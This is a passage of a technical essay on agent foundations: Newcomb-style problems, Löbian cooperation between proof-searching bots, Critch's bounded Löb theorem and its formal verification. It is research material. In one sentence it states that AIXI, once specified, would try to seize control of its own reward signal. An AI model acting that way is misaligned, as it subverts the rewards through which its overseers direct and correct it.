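With perfect play, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon calls this "of the nature of an existence theorem", since nobody has a practical way to tell which of the three applies to a given position. The fixed-point theorems behind reflective oracles and self-describing probabilities likewise prove that something exists without giving a practical way to find it.

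There may also be several fixed points. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and will pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and a third is for each driver to pick a side at random. Each equilibrium has its own reflective oracle, and the theory does not explain how the two drivers would come to use the same one. If one driver consulted the "left" oracle and the other the "right" oracle, they would crash, even though each made the best choice according to their own oracle.

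The objection to unbounded computation applies to some constructions more than others. A match between modal agents has exactly one solution, which we can calculate. Logical induction finds approximate prices by brute force, so the problem is how long it takes.

### An agent that loses by thinking longer

If every agent can search without limit, the theory cannot represent one agent reasoning for longer than another. That difference can decide the outcome of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor fills the million-dollar box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone.

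Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", which Slepnev posted on LessWrong in 2011 under the title *Example decision theory problem*. The predictor understands the agent's decision rule but lacks the computing power to run the agent. The agent has enough to run the predictor, so it can find out whether the opaque box is full. Taking both boxes gives it $1,000 more either way, so it takes both. The predictor foresees this from the agent's rule and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000.

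We can check this reasoning with the agent Slepnev described in 2011, which has an oracle for provability in a system S and follows the chicken rule. Suppose the predictor searches for a proof in S, of at most k symbols, that the agent takes one box, and fills the box only if it finds such a proof.

1. Because of the chicken rule, a sound S cannot prove that the agent takes one box.
2. The predictor's search ends without finding a proof, and the box stays empty.
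3. S can verify this by following the search, which is finite. So S proves that taking one box pays nothing and taking both pays $1,000.
4. The agent takes both boxes.

Suppose instead that the agent can search only for a limited time, and that the predictor runs the agent's whole program before filling the box. The agent cannot follow the predictor's run to the end, because that run takes longer than the agent's own search. But it can prove from the code that the prediction will match its choice, so taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. If it also searches far enough to apply the chicken rule, it takes one box.

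| Who can reason for longer | What the agent proves about its options | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor | One box pays $1,000,000; both pay $1,000 | One box | $1,000,000 |
| The agent | One box pays nothing; both pay $1,000 | Both boxes | $1,000 |

The agent with more computing power ends up poorer. It could avoid this by deciding how to respond before using its knowledge of the prediction, provided the predictor could recognise that it would do so.

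Slepnev's result that his agent takes one box assumes that the predictor can run the agent, including its oracle. The result does not carry over to a predictor weaker than the agent. The objection to unlimited search is correct here, because the theorem leaves out limits on the predictor's computing power, which affect whether the agent takes one box.

### IndignationBot

Critch's posts ask whether strange behaviour in agents that reason about themselves is also a product of unlimited computation. His main example, which he defines in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 1*, is a program that searches for a proof of this statement:

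**If IndignationBot cooperates with the opponent, the opponent defects against IndignationBot.**

IndignationBot defects if it finds a proof that the opponent will defect if IndignationBot cooperates. Otherwise it cooperates. This rule is meant to punish opponents that would defect even if IndignationBot cooperated. If A stands for "IndignationBot cooperates" and B for "the opponent cooperates", the rule is A ↔ ¬□(A → ¬B).

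In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 2*, Critch shows that IndignationBot defects against CooperateBot, although we would expect it to cooperate because CooperateBot never defects. Let P be the statement that IndignationBot defects, and suppose PA proves P. PA then also proves "if IndignationBot cooperates, CooperateBot defects", because P makes the if-part false. IndignationBot finds this proof and defects, so P is true. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P.

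The argument uses no facts about CooperateBot. IndignationBot therefore defects against every opponent and differs from DefectBot only in having more complicated code. The cause is a spurious proof, as in the five-and-ten problem.

In the third post, Critch asks whether infinity might cause the odd behaviour. An infinite set can be the same size as a part of itself, which is impossible for a finite set. A picture can contain perfect smaller copies of itself only if it has infinite precision. So perhaps an infinite reasoner can model itself more completely than any finite one, and the odd behaviour would vanish for agents with limited resources.

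Critch also points out that the original argument does not show that a FairBot searching only for proofs of at most 10¹⁰⁰ symbols cooperates with a copy of itself. PA can show that this FairBot cooperates if a proof of its cooperation exists within that length. Applying Löb's theorem would require PA to show the same for a proof of any length, but this FairBot ignores longer proofs.

Some people had told Critch they expected the limited agents to behave the same way, but he had never seen a satisfactory proof and was suspicious. He then proved it himself with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and reported the results in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*. If the proof budget is large enough, two FairBots with the same budget cooperate, and IndignationBot still defects against CooperateBot. FairBots with different budgets also cooperate if both budgets are above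 some threshold and each program searches a little further when its opponent's code is longer.

Critch concluded that the results did not depend on infinite resources. For these agents, they also hold under bounded computation, though showing this took a separate theorem. He suspected that similar behaviour could appear outside formal logic, even in neural networks designed for abstract reasoning. The theorem does not establish this, and he admitted that it is much harder to make precise.

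### The case for solving the unlimited problem first

Defenders of unbounded analysis often cite Shannon's chess paper, in which he explains how a machine could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards. He estimates the number of lines at about 10¹²⁰ and says that a machine checking one every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. At that rate, 10¹²⁰ lines would actually take about 10¹⁰⁶ years.

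Shannon then describes a practical program. It also assumes that each side picks its best move, but it looks only a few moves ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are. The estimate is mainly a count of pieces, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. The practical program has the same structure as the impossible one, with estimates in place of the final results. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 47 years later, with the help of several new ideas.

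*Unbounded analysis* compares Shannon with Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess. Poe reasoned that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move has to follow from another. He lacked the idea of searching through possible moves, and more powerful machinery would not have supplied it. The essay concludes that if we can't write a program that solves a problem even with unlimited computing power, we are confused about what the problem requires.

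Soares applies this test to AI. Suppose we have a computer the size of Jupiter and want it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. We know in principle how to make a program maximise a score received from outside. It can try every simple enough hypothesis about where the score comes from, and choose the actions that the successful hypotheses favour. But it treats each hypothesis as a black box that predicts observations. To maximise diamond, it would have to look inside its model of the world and find the carbon atoms, even after discoveries in physics had changed the model. Soares argues that we don't know how to write even a slow version of this program, so faster computers would not be enough.

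Both works stress that the aim is to find the right concepts, not to run the program. Exact definitions also make a proposal easier to criticise. According to *Unbounded analysis*, once Hutter had fully specified AIXI, people could show that it would try to seize control of its own reward signal, and nobody could reply that they had meant something else.

The chess comparison supports some constructions better than others. Shannon's search is finite because the rules end any game in which fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, so a large enough computer could complete it. FairBot's search never ends when no proof exists, so no computer could complete it. The version of FairBot with a proof budget is closer to Shannon's perfect player.

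*Unbounded analysis* also warns of ways the method can fail. Since nobody can run the code, mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed. A theorist may also assume away the hard part of a problem. For example, an agent could approve its successor by simulating it exactly, but then the agent would have to be larger than the successor, which defeats the purpose. The essay advises stating what went wrong as a new requirement, in this case that the agent must approve the successor without foreseeing its decisions. Another mistake is to name the hard part but leave it undefined, as when a formula includes a term for "the value of everything the agent does to its own hardware" that nobody knows how to calculate.

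### Can unlimited computing power make a problem misleading?

Some of Soares's readers thought that assuming unlimited computing power could lead researchers to the wrong problem. Jacob Cannell suggested that it encourages them to extrapolate every possible future, which makes defining a goal over all of them seem impossible. Soares replied that an agent with more computing power than it needs can leave the excess unused.

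Agent simulates predictor shows that this reply needs a qualification. An agent can ignore its extra computing power, but it needs a reason to, and in that problem the predictor must also be able to tell that it will. An agent that always uses every proof available to it will do worse than the weaker agent.

Kaj Sotala gave a more specific criticism of the diamond example. An agent with unlimited computing power can derive everything from one detailed model of the world, which raises the question of what happens to its goal when that model turns out not to contain carbon atoms. An agent with limited resources never has a single true model. It switches between rough and detailed models as needed and has to keep its concept of carbon consistent across them. Sotala expected that anyone building a general AI would have to solve this problem, whether or not they were concerned about safety.

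Shannon makes a similar point about chess in his paper. If two players had unlimited intellect, they would look at the board and either one would resign immediately or they would agree to a draw. In the theory of perfect play, every position is won, drawn or lost, so a tiny winning advantage is as good as checkmate next move. Human players also need to know how hard a win will be to achieve, which these values don't measure. Shannon took the structure of his program from the solution that requires unlimited computation, but he had to get the piece values from the experience of chess players.

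### Doubts about whether real systems resemble these agents

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed five of MIRI's recent results with its technical advisers and outside academics. Its advisers generally did not believe that solving the problems on MIRI's theoretical agenda would be crucial for reducing risks from advanced AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. The reviewers found most of the work nontrivial but unimpressive, though Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on model polymorphism was a notable exception. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations", and called its judgement about relevance particularly tentative.

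The advisers mainly doubted whether systems built by deep learning would resemble anything the theory describes. A faster algorithm would not remove that doubt, so their verdict was not against unbounded computation in particular. Four of the five results concerned how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to prove, which is a problem only for reasoners with limited resources. One of the four, Kosoy's 2015 draft on "optimal predictors", treated such probabilities as the output of approximation algorithms, so computational complexity was part of the theory from the start. It received very mixed reviews.

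Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave more detailed reasons in 2017. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete theoretical description of an ideal agent, such as AIXI, to predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. He also thought that an approximation that used little enough computation to run might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. He gave MIRI's approach about a 20% chance of helping significantly if it matured and people did little other work on alignment, and about a 10% chance once he took other research into account. Critch's theorem resolves the worry about approximation for FairBot, but that worry has to be resolved separately for each construction.

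Fallenstein and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on program verification, discussed the Löbian obstacle at length on LessWrong. Steinhardt pointed out that although no method can verify every possible rewrite, an agent chooses its own rewrites and can stick to ones that are easy to verify. For example, it could sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, record which groups can lead to which, and check the resulting diagram mechanically.

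Fallenstein replied that the obstacle remains even if the agent doesn't have to verify every possible rewrite. An agent that starts a long line of successors has to trust the millionth, whose design it could not understand. Checking its own next rewrite in detail doesn't give it that trust. It needs a general reason to expect each successor to build only safe successors, and Löb's theorem blocks the obvious reason, which is that whatever a successor proves safe is safe.

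Another participant thought the obstacle arises only because MIRI chose to study agents that use formal logic, and that an agent could instead test its successor in simulation. Testing avoids Löb's theorem, but the agent can test only a sample of situations, and it can't fully simulate a successor larger than itself.

Steinhardt mainly objected that the argument for studying Löb's theorem was very abstract. He wanted concrete examples, and his own experience with program analysis gave him reason to doubt it. Fallenstein could offer simple logical models in which the obstacle appears, but no realistic self-improving AI that runs into it, because nobody knew how to write one. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not face the obstacle, but doubted that such reasoning is reliable enough to approve billions of rewrites. Steinhardt thought some method closer to human reasoning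 than to formal proof would probably be safe enough. Fallenstein thought this was possible but not very likely.

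## Do the results survive when proofs have a limited length?

A FairBot that searches only for proofs of at most k symbols always halts, but the earlier proof that two FairBots cooperate doesn't apply to it. Let p(k) be the statement "FairBot with proof budget k cooperates with a copy of itself", and write □ₖP for the sentence "P has a proof in S of at most k symbols". S can prove □ₖp(k) → p(k) from FairBot's code, but Löb's theorem requires a proof of □p(k) → p(k), which also covers proofs longer than k symbols.

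We also can't just replace □ with □ₖ in Löb's theorem, because the result is false. Suppose k is 1,000. For any sentence P, S can prove □ₖP → P by checking every text of at most 1,000 symbols. If one of them is a proof of P, then S proves P, and the implication follows. If none is, S can prove that □ₖP is false, and the implication also follows. This works even when P is 0 = 1, so a version of Löb's theorem for one fixed limit would imply that S is inconsistent.

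Checking every text requires a separate proof for each limit k. FairBot's code lets S prove in a single proof that □ₖp(k) → p(k) holds for every k, which is stronger. If S had such a proof for 0 = 1, it would prove Con(S), which a consistent S cannot prove. A version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs therefore has to assume that S has a single proof of the implication for every k.

### Critch's parametric theorem

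Critch proved such a theorem in a 2016 preprint, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, and published a version in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019 as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*. Let p(k) be any formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that sets the limit on proof length for each k.

**If S proves "for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k)", then there is a threshold k̂ such that S proves "for every k greater than k̂, p(k)".**

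The theorem holds only if f(k) grows faster than E(c log₂ k) for every constant c. Here log₂ k is roughly the number of digits of k in binary, and E is a *proof expansion function*. If a sentence has a proof of n symbols, S can prove that this proof exists, and that second proof has at most E(n) symbols.

The logarithm appears because a proof of p(k) has to contain k, which takes about log₂ k symbols to write. If f(k) were smaller than this, no proof of p(k) could be short enough. The theorem's hypothesis would then be true even for an absurd formula such as "k ≠ k", because its if-part would be false. E appears because the argument uses internal necessitation, the step in which S proves that a proof exists.

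Critch expects, but does not prove, that E(n) is roughly proportional to n in practical theorem provers. If each line of a proof records which earlier lines it uses, checking the proof mostly means comparing strings of symbols, which takes work proportional to their length. If E(n) is roughly proportional to n, f only has to grow faster than log₂ k.

### The proof, with the length of each step

The proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem but keeps track of lengths. It relies on three facts, which S can also prove about itself:

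- *Specialising*: if S proves "for every k, φ(k)" in N symbols, then for any particular k it proves φ(k) in about 2N + log₂ k symbols.
- *Combining*: a proof of P → Q with a symbols and a proof of P with b symbols give a proof of Q with a + b + c symbols, where the constant c does not depend on P or Q.
- *Self-checking*: if P has a proof of at most n symbols, S can prove this in at most E(n) symbols.

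Critch keeps these lengths small with two choices of notation. S represents numbers in binary, whereas PA's usual notation represents 5 as "plus one" applied five times to zero. In that notation, writing out k would use up a budget of k symbols. S also allows abbreviations, so a long formula or number has to appear in full only once in a proof.

The argument needs two intermediate limits, g(k) and h(k). Critch chooses g to grow faster than log₂ k, but slowly enough that f(k) grows faster than E(g(k)). He then chooses h to grow faster than E(g(k)) but more slowly than f(k). A g-proof is a proof of at most g(k) symbols, an h-proof is one of at most h(k) symbols, and an f-proof is one of at most f(k) symbols.

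The self-referential sentence ψ becomes a formula ψ(k), equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a g-proof, then p(k)". The ordinary diagonal lemma would give a different sentence for each k, each with its own proof. Critch's parametric version starts with a formula with two variables and substitutes a code number for only one of them. The other variable, k, stays free, so a single proof establishes the equivalence for every k.

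S proves each line of the table for all k above some bound.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ(k) is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a g-proof, then p(k)". | parametric diagonal lemma, with one proof for every k |
| 2 | "If ψ(k), then line 1's if–then statement" has a proof of about c log₂ k symbols. | specialising line 1 |
| 3 | If ψ(k) has a g-proof, and "ψ(k) has a g-proof" has an h-proof, then p(k) has a proof of about g(k) + h(k) + c log₂ k symbols. | line 2 and combining, twice |
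| 4 | If ψ(k) has a g-proof, then "ψ(k) has a g-proof" has an h-proof. | self-checking, because E(g(k)) is below h(k) |
| 5 | If ψ(k) has a g-proof, then p(k) has an f-proof. | lines 3 and 4, because the total length is below f(k) |
| 6 | If ψ(k) has a g-proof, then p(k). | line 5 and the hypothesis |
| 7 | ψ(k) | lines 1 and 6, with one proof of N symbols for every k |
| 8 | ψ(k) has a g-proof. | specialising line 7, because 2N + log₂ k is below g(k) |
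| 9 | p(k) | lines 6 and 8 |

The length comparisons in lines 4, 5 and 8 hold only when k is large enough, which is why there is a threshold k̂. S also has to prove these comparisons, but this is routine for a simple function such as f(k) = k.

Suppose k = 1,000,000, f(k) = k, and self-checking causes no expansion, so E(n) = n. Then log₂ k is about 20. In this case, Critch suggests g(k) = √(log₂ k × f(k)), which is about 4,500, and h(k) = √(f(k) × g(k)), which is about 67,000. Line 3 needs a little over 71,000 symbols, well below a million.

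These figures ignore the unknown constants, which could easily affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. For line 8 to hold, 2N + log₂ k must be below 4,500, so the whole formal proof up to line 7 could have at most about 2,200 symbols. A formal proof of these facts about S from its axioms would surely be much longer. If N were a billion, k would have to be about 7 × 10¹⁶, even with no expansion.

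### Two FairBots with the same budget

For two FairBots with the same code, the theorem applies with f(k) = k. S can prove from their code that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k. If k grows faster than E(c log₂ k), S then proves p(k) for every k above some threshold, so the two FairBots cooperate. As k grows, the proof they need becomes short compared with the length limit k, because it only specialises one general proof to k. Doubling k lengthens this proof by about one symbol.

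A program can behave differently if its limit on proof length is too small. Critch and colleagues illustrate this with CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). With a limit of 10 characters, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot, because any proof that DefectBot defects is longer than that. It finds a proof and defects when the limit is a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages.

The theorem also covers programs that act partly at random. Suppose each program searches for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. Critch and colleagues show that if q is at least 1/2 and the budget is large enough, both programs cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. If their random choices are independent, the probability is at least q². For q = 0.9, these lower bounds are 0.8 and 0.81.

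### Programs with different code and budgets

Suppose one FairBot can search proofs of up to a million symbols, and its opponent's limit is a number with two million binary digits. The first program can't write out the second program's limit in a proof, so it can't prove that the second will cooperate. Critch deals with this by letting programs search longer proofs when their opponent's code is longer.

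Let G be an increasing function, and let ℓ be the length of the opponent's code. A program with budget k is *G-fair* if S proves that it cooperates whenever a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols shows that the opponent cooperates with it. A FairBot with this extended search is G-fair. CooperateBot is also G-fair, because it cooperates whether or not there is a proof, so being G-fair does not protect a program from exploitation.

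Critch proves that if G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs A and B cooperate when both budgets are above some threshold. Let p(k) be the statement "for all m and n greater than k, A with budget m and B with budget n cooperate with each other".

1. Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, and take any m and n greater than k.
2. Specialising the proof to m and then to n gives a proof that A cooperates, with at most about 4f(k) + 2 log₂ m + log₂ n symbols.
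3. B's own budget n easily covers log₂ n symbols. The extra allowance G(ℓ) covers the rest, because A's code contains the number m and so has at least log₂ m symbols.
4. B therefore finds the proof and cooperates. By the same reasoning, A cooperates too, so p(k) is true.

S can carry out this argument for every large k, so the parametric theorem applies and S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

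G(ℓ) must be greater than 6f(2^ℓ), where f meets the condition of the parametric theorem but grows more slowly than k. Because f can grow very slowly, the search need not be exponentially longer, even though G depends on f(2^ℓ). If the resources needed for self-checking grow linearly, we can take f(k) = (log₂ k)², so f(2^ℓ) is ℓ². Against an opponent with 1,000 symbols of code, a program would then search through proofs up to about 6 million symbols longer than its basic limit.

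### Could the threshold be a non-standard number?

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, accepted that the theorem might be correct but doubted that it applies to real programs. PA's axioms allow non-standard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number, and Stevens worried that the threshold k̂ might be one of these. Every budget we could give a real program would then be below the threshold, so two real FairBots might never find the proof they need.

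The later statement of the theorem by Critch and colleagues shows that this cannot happen. Its threshold is an ordinary natural number k₂, and S proves "for every k greater than k₂, p(k)". We choose k₂ from outside S, by comparing how fast the functions in the proof grow, and then write it into the sentence that S proves, which is possible only for ordinary numbers. For any ordinary k above k₂, S proves p(k), and because S is sound, p(k) is true of the program we run.

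The practical worry behind the objection remains. Critch and colleagues do not calculate k₂, and an ordinary number can still be far too large for any machine.

### A concrete proof system and a computer-checked proof

Critch and colleagues also assume, without proof, that self-checking scales linearly. Duclaux and colleagues remove this assumption for one proof system, PA with an extra axiom about the two actions, and measure proof length in symbols. They use the proof language Lean to prove a bounded version of Löb's theorem for this system and to prove that two FairBots cooperate.

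Language models wrote most of the Lean code, which runs to about 159,000 lines, but Lean's kernel checks every proof regardless of who wrote it. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements themselves. Readers still have to check that these express the intended claims, but they don't have to read every line, because the results rest on ten definitions and an existing library of formalised logic.

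About 96,000 of the lines prove a bound on the length of self-checking. Duclaux and colleagues show that if a sentence has a proof of n symbols, then S can prove that such a proof exists, using a number of symbols bounded by a polynomial in n of degree 16. This is much weaker than a linear bound, but it is enough because the Löbian argument applies self-checking only to proofs whose length is at most a fixed power of log₂ k. Raising that length to the 16th power gives a larger fixed power of log₂ k, which is still below k for large enough k. An exponential bound such as 2ⁿ would not be enough, because when n is c log₂ k it equals kᶜ, which is not below k if c is 1 or more.

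Duclaux and colleagues prove that a threshold exists but do not compute it. To show that S proves a sentence, they often show that the sentence holds in every model of S's axioms. Gödel's completeness theorem then guarantees that a proof exists but gives no bound on its length. The threshold depends on that length, so it remains unknown. Some other results need no threshold. For example, FairBot defects against DefectBot at every budget, because a sound system never proves that DefectBot cooperates.

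The table compares k with (log₂ k)¹⁶, ignoring all constants, to give a rough idea of how large k must be to exceed a polynomial of degree 16 in log k. This calculation is separate from their results.

| k | (log₂ k)¹⁶ |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ | 2⁶⁴ |
| 2⁶⁴ | 2⁹⁶ |
| 2¹⁰⁸ | slightly more than 2¹⁰⁸ |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹²⁸ |

The power of the logarithm falls below k for good only near k = 2¹⁰⁸, or about 3 × 10³². The true threshold could be lower, because degree 16 is only an upper limit on how fast the work of self-checking grows. The growth may be close to linear, as Critch expects, and there may also be a shorter proof that the FairBots cooperate. The threshold could also be higher, because the calculation leaves out the constants and the length of the general proof.

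Even if the threshold is small, running these programs could still be infeasible. A limit on proof length makes the search finite, but the number of candidate proofs to check grows exponentially with the limit. Duclaux and colleagues call the search computationally impractical, so they prove what the programs would do instead of running them.

### DIMCID defects against everyone

Critch and colleagues describe a program called DIMCID, short for "defect if my cooperation implies defection", which is IndignationBot with a proof budget. As an easy exercise, they ask what happens when DIMCID plays CooperateBot, and answer that both cooperate.

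Duclaux and colleagues show that this answer is wrong when the budget is large enough. They use the argument for IndignationBot but keep track of proof lengths. Adding a few symbols to a proof that DIMCID defects gives a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects". So if the first proof has at most k/2 symbols, and k is large enough to leave room for the extra ones, DIMCID finds the second proof and defects. S can prove this for every large k, so the parametric theorem with f(k) = k/2 shows that, whatever its opponent, DIMCID defects for every k above some threshold. The mistaken answer also conflicts with Critch's own earlier result about IndignationBot. A few lines after the exercise, Critch and colleagues use the same kind of argument to prove that two copies of DIMCID defect against each other.

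The result also settles FairBot against DIMCID, a match they had listed as an open problem. For large budgets, DIMCID defects. A sound proof system therefore never proves that DIMCID cooperates, so FairBot defects too.

CIMCIC, a program with a similar rule, avoids this problem. It cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, and otherwise defects. Critch and colleagues show that with a large enough budget it cooperates with its own copies and with FairBot. DIMCID defects when it finds its proof, which makes "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" true whatever the opponent does. But because CIMCIC cooperates when it finds its proof, the implication it proved is true only if the opponent cooperates too. No opponent can therefore exploit CIMCIC if its proof system is sound.

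### FairBot against its mirror image

CupodBot is FairBot with cooperation and defection exchanged. Duclaux and colleagues call the bounded FairBot DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", to show the symmetry. Critch and colleagues conjectured that when the two programs play each other with the same large budget, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but could not prove it.

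For programs with unlimited search, this result follows immediately from the chain of worlds. At world 0 everything is provable, so DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. Each does the opposite of what the other is trying to prove, so neither search succeeds at any later world, where DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Length limits make the match harder to analyse. For both programs to cooperate, DupocBot would need a proof that CupodBot's search fails. This is impossible when searches are unlimited, because a consistent S cannot prove that any such search for proofs in S fails. But S can prove that a limited search fails, by checking every text within the limit. To rule out mutual cooperation, we would have to show that no such proof fits within DupocBot's limit.

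Symmetry seems to offer a way around this, but Critch and colleagues point out a gap in the argument. If DupocBot and CupodBot are exact mirror images, they should take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it would have to be the one that defects. However, exchanging the actions in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. For example, if S represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, a short proof about one action may have no equally short counterpart about the other.

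Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by making the proof system itself symmetrical. Its language has a name for each action, and the extra axiom states that one name stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The proof then has four steps:

1. Take any proof in S and exchange the two names throughout. Every logical step remains valid, and the axioms of PA do not contain the names. The extra axiom becomes a reordered version of itself, which S also has as an axiom. The result is therefore a valid proof of exactly the same length.
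2. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. Exchanging the names turns this sentence into "DupocBot defects against CupodBot", which is what CupodBot tries to prove. With equal budgets, both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot would defect. S would have proved something false, which is impossible because S is sound.
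4. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Step 2 requires some care because sentences in S refer to programs by code numbers, and swapping the names of the actions would leave an ordinary number unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to each program with an expression that contains those names, so that swapping them turns the expression for DupocBot into the expression for CupodBot.

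This proof doesn't use Löb's theorem, and its conclusion holds at every budget, with no unknown threshold. But it depends on the symmetry of the proof system, whereas Critch and colleagues posed the problem for a much wider class of systems. The symmetry also helps only when the two programs are mirror images. Duclaux and colleagues study twelve programs, which form 78 pairings, counting each program's match with itself. The outcomes of nine pairings remain undecided because they depend on how long a proof must be to show that a limited search fails.

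## What does it cost a bounded reasoner to trust itself or to certify a failed search?

A limit on proof length guarantees that a search ends, but not that it ends in a useful time. The search that Critch and colleagues write out in code tries every text in alphabetical order. A text of 100 symbols is hardly long enough for one line of a formal proof, but an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 8 × 10¹⁶⁹ texts of exactly that length, and each further symbol multiplies the number by 50. A machine that had tried a billion billion texts per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

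Trying texts in a better order can greatly shorten the search for a proof. Critch and colleagues point out that two DupocBots (FairBots with a proof budget) would cooperate within a fraction of a second if the first text they tried was the proof that they cooperate. But the order helps only when a proof exists. There is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so a program that works by trying texts has to try every text within its budget before it defects.

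### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

In March 1956, Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann to ask how much better a machine could do than try every text when looking for a proof. He wanted to know how fast the number of steps needed to decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols must grow with n. Gödel thought the number might grow only in proportion to n or n², and wrote that a machine could then take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. Von Neumann was seriously ill by then, and no reply is known.

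Computer scientists later made the question precise with the class NP, the problems whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Finding a short proof is such a problem. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) notes that if a program can recognise the axioms in polynomial time, it can also check proofs in polynomial time.

The problem is also NP-complete, which means that a polynomial method for it would give one for every problem in NP. A standard NP-complete problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes a formula true, when the formula is built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". We can write "such a choice exists" as a sentence of arithmetic. If there is such a choice, S has a short proof that states the choice and checks that it makes the formula true. If there isn't, the sentence is false, and a sound S has no proof of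 it. A fast method for finding short proofs would therefore solve the standard problem too.

This result requires the length limit k to be written in unary, as a row of k strokes. In ordinary digits, a billion takes only ten symbols, so just writing out a proof of that length would take far too long compared with the length of the question.

Most computer scientists expect that no polynomial method exists, but nobody has proved it. NP-completeness concerns the hardest sentences, so the proof that two DupocBots cooperate may still be easy to find for a program designed to look for the right kind of argument.

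### How long must a proof of limited self-trust be?

S can prove □ₖφ → φ for any fixed k by checking every text of at most k symbols, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent an agent from trusting its own short proofs. But when φ has no short proof, this method must rule out every such text one by one, and the resulting proof is too long for any agent to write down. The question is whether S has a shorter proof of □ₖφ → φ.

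Taking φ to be 0 = 1 turns the implication into Con(S, k), the statement that no proof of at most k symbols ends in a contradiction. An agent that trusts all its short proofs must therefore be able to prove at least this much. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that the shortest proof of Con(S, n) in S has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0 that depends on S. Pudlák explains that the argument adapts Gödel's original one to proofs of limited length:

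1. Let δ be the sentence "I have no proof in S of at most n symbols". If δ had such a proof, it would be false, and a sound S would have proved something false. So δ is true, and all its proofs have more than n symbols.
2. S can reason about this too. If δ had a proof of at most n symbols, S could confirm that the proof exists, and so refute δ. The proof and the refutation together would be a contradiction of at most p(n) symbols, where p is a polynomial.
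3. Con(S, p(n)) therefore implies δ, and S has a short proof of this implication. A proof of Con(S, p(n)) with far fewer than n symbols would give a proof of δ that is too short.

The polynomial p determines how strong the bound is. If p had degree 16, like the bound that Duclaux and colleagues proved for self-checking, ε would be about 1/16. For n = 1,000,000 and ignoring constants, the bound would be two or three symbols, which is useless. Pudlák improved the bound to about n/(log₂ n)², or about 2,500 symbols for the same n, for proofs in which one may name an object after proving that it exists.

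Pudlák also proved upper bounds. For PA and for the standard axioms of set theory, the shortest proof of Con(S, n) grows only polynomially with n, so it is far shorter than a proof that checks every text. A proof of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and S can define truth for formulas up to any fixed complexity, although it cannot define truth for all its formulas. S can then show that every line of a short proof is true, so no such proof ends in 0 = 1, which is false. For some systems with finitely many axioms, Pudlák showed that the length grows only in proportion to n, again for proofs that may name objects.

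Pudlák shows, however, that if one of his conjectures is true, we can extend any system S to one whose proofs of its own limited consistency grow faster than every polynomial.

### A failed search with no certificate inside the budget

Suppose a program searches for a proof of at most k symbols, finds none, and falls back on its default action. Other programs may need to prove that it will do this. Call a proof that the search fails a certificate. S always has one, because the search is finite, but it may be longer than k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program they call AntiBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy, and otherwise defects.

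1. Suppose such a proof exists. AntiBot finds it and cooperates, so S has proved something false, which a sound S cannot do.
2. So there is no such proof, the search fails, and AntiBot defects.
3. A certificate of at most k symbols, showing that the search fails and AntiBot therefore defects, would be exactly the proof that AntiBot was looking for. Step 2 rules it out.

AntiBot's certificate must therefore have more than k symbols. The argument gives no upper limit, and it doesn't show that other failed searches need equally long certificates.

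AntiBot also gives a lower bound on the length of a proof of self-trust, though this is an inference from their argument. Let φ be "AntiBot defects against its copy". From AntiBot's code, S can quickly prove that φ holds exactly when □ₖφ is false. Suppose S also proves □ₖφ → φ, which says that the search can be trusted about φ. Then □ₖφ would imply both φ and its negation, so S can prove that □ₖφ is false, and hence that φ is true. These extra steps only have to mention k, so they add a number of symbols roughly proportional to log₂ k. Since every proof of φ has more than k symbols, the proof of □ₖφ → φ must itself have nearly k symbols or more.

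### DupocBot against CupodTrollBot

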